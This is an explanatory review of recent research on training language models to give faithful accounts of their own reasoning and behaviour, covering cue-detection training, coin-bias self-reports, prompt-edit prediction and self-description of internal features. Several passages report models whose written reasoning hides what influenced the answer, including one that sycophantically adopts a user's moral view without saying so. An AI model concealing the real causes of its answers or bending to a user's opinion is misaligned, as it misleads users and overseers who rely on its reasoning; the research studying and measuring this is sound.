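If researchers can score explanations by how well they predict a model's behavior, they can also train models to write explanations that score higher. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies this kind of training to the reasoning that models write before they answer.

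In the main experiments, each question included a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. A second model, the simulator, read the first model's reasoning and predicted how that model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state how the cue had influenced it, stopping when the simulator predicted correctly or after ten attempts. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

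One question asked whether it was wrong for someone to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that it would normally call the act wrong but was changing its answer to match the user's view. The training rewarded the model for reporting the cue's influence, not for resisting it.

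Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts also ran a simulator that saw the answers but not the reasoning. It did not improve, so the gain came from the models' written reasoning.

Results were much weaker on more varied changes to the questions, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". Accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets this was because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning was more informative. Training on one kind of change did not help with the other. Training also barely helped with cues that argued against an answer, raising the detection score from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. The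 models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained models to make general statements about their behaviour. In one experiment, a model learned to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias, and had to state the chance of heads for a named coin. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the stated bias gave to the model's own flips. If the model produced three heads and one tail, for example, a stated bias of 0.75 would give that sequence a probability of 0.75<sup>3</sup> × 0.25 = 0.105. A stated bias of 0.5 would give it 0.063 and so earn a smaller reward.

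The researchers tested the method on ten coins they had left out of this training. R<sup>2</sup> between the stated biases and the model's actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as when they trained a model directly on the true biases of the other coins.

They also trained a model to state rules for when it would refuse a user's request. A separate model read these rules and predicted refusals on new requests, and its score rose from 36% to 92%. The same reward can instead change the model's behaviour to fit its stated rules, which reduced harmful responses on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. Both approaches make the rules more accurate, but only the first explains the model as it already was.

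### Behaviour found in ordinary use

In the experiments with planted cues and imaginary coins, the researchers chose the causes of the model's answers in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts and investigated it by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that generated random numbers, giving the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When the program investigating the error renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

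The researchers used thousands of such experiments to produce yes/no questions with measured answers, such as "would renaming the parameters change your description?". They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less.

Two models trained on these questions became better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. The improvement carried over to prompts from a different source and to planted cues, neither of which they had been trained on. After training, they were about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, but not clearly better. Claude Opus 4.8 is a stronger model that read the same conversations without this training.

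Training models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. A model can therefore learn to answer "would this change your answer?" without learning to identify the cause unprompted, which is what users usually want from an explanation.

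Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors access to three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

### Describing internal computations

The work so far checks explanations against a model's answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, checked them against measurements taken inside the model. They trained language models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

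- What kind of text activates a given internal feature? A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for instance, might represent city names.
- How does the output change if researchers replace some internal activity with activity from another input?
- How does the output change if they remove part of the input?

Researchers can answer the last two questions by experiment. For the first, Li and colleagues compared the trained model's description of each feature with an existing one produced by automated analysis, and a judge model scored their similarity from 0 to 100. They also checked how well a description predicted where in a text the feature would be active, a form of simulation applied to a single feature. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B.

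| Model trained to describe the features | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activity aligned beforehand | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| No training, copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, because the target model described itself better than a much larger model or a model from another family described it. But two close relatives of the target described it just as well, and the larger model made up most of the difference once the researchers had trained a mapping between its internal activity and the target's.

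*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while any other model first has to learn to read them. The results in the table fit this account well, and the account doesn't require anything like introspection in the psychological sense.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access in behaviour, which needs no such translation. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same experimental results about each other as about themselves. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The outsiders in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues had no such training, which may be why they fell slightly behind. The test by Karvonen and colleagues covered only two small models answering yes/no questions, so larger models or free-text explanations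 might give a different result.
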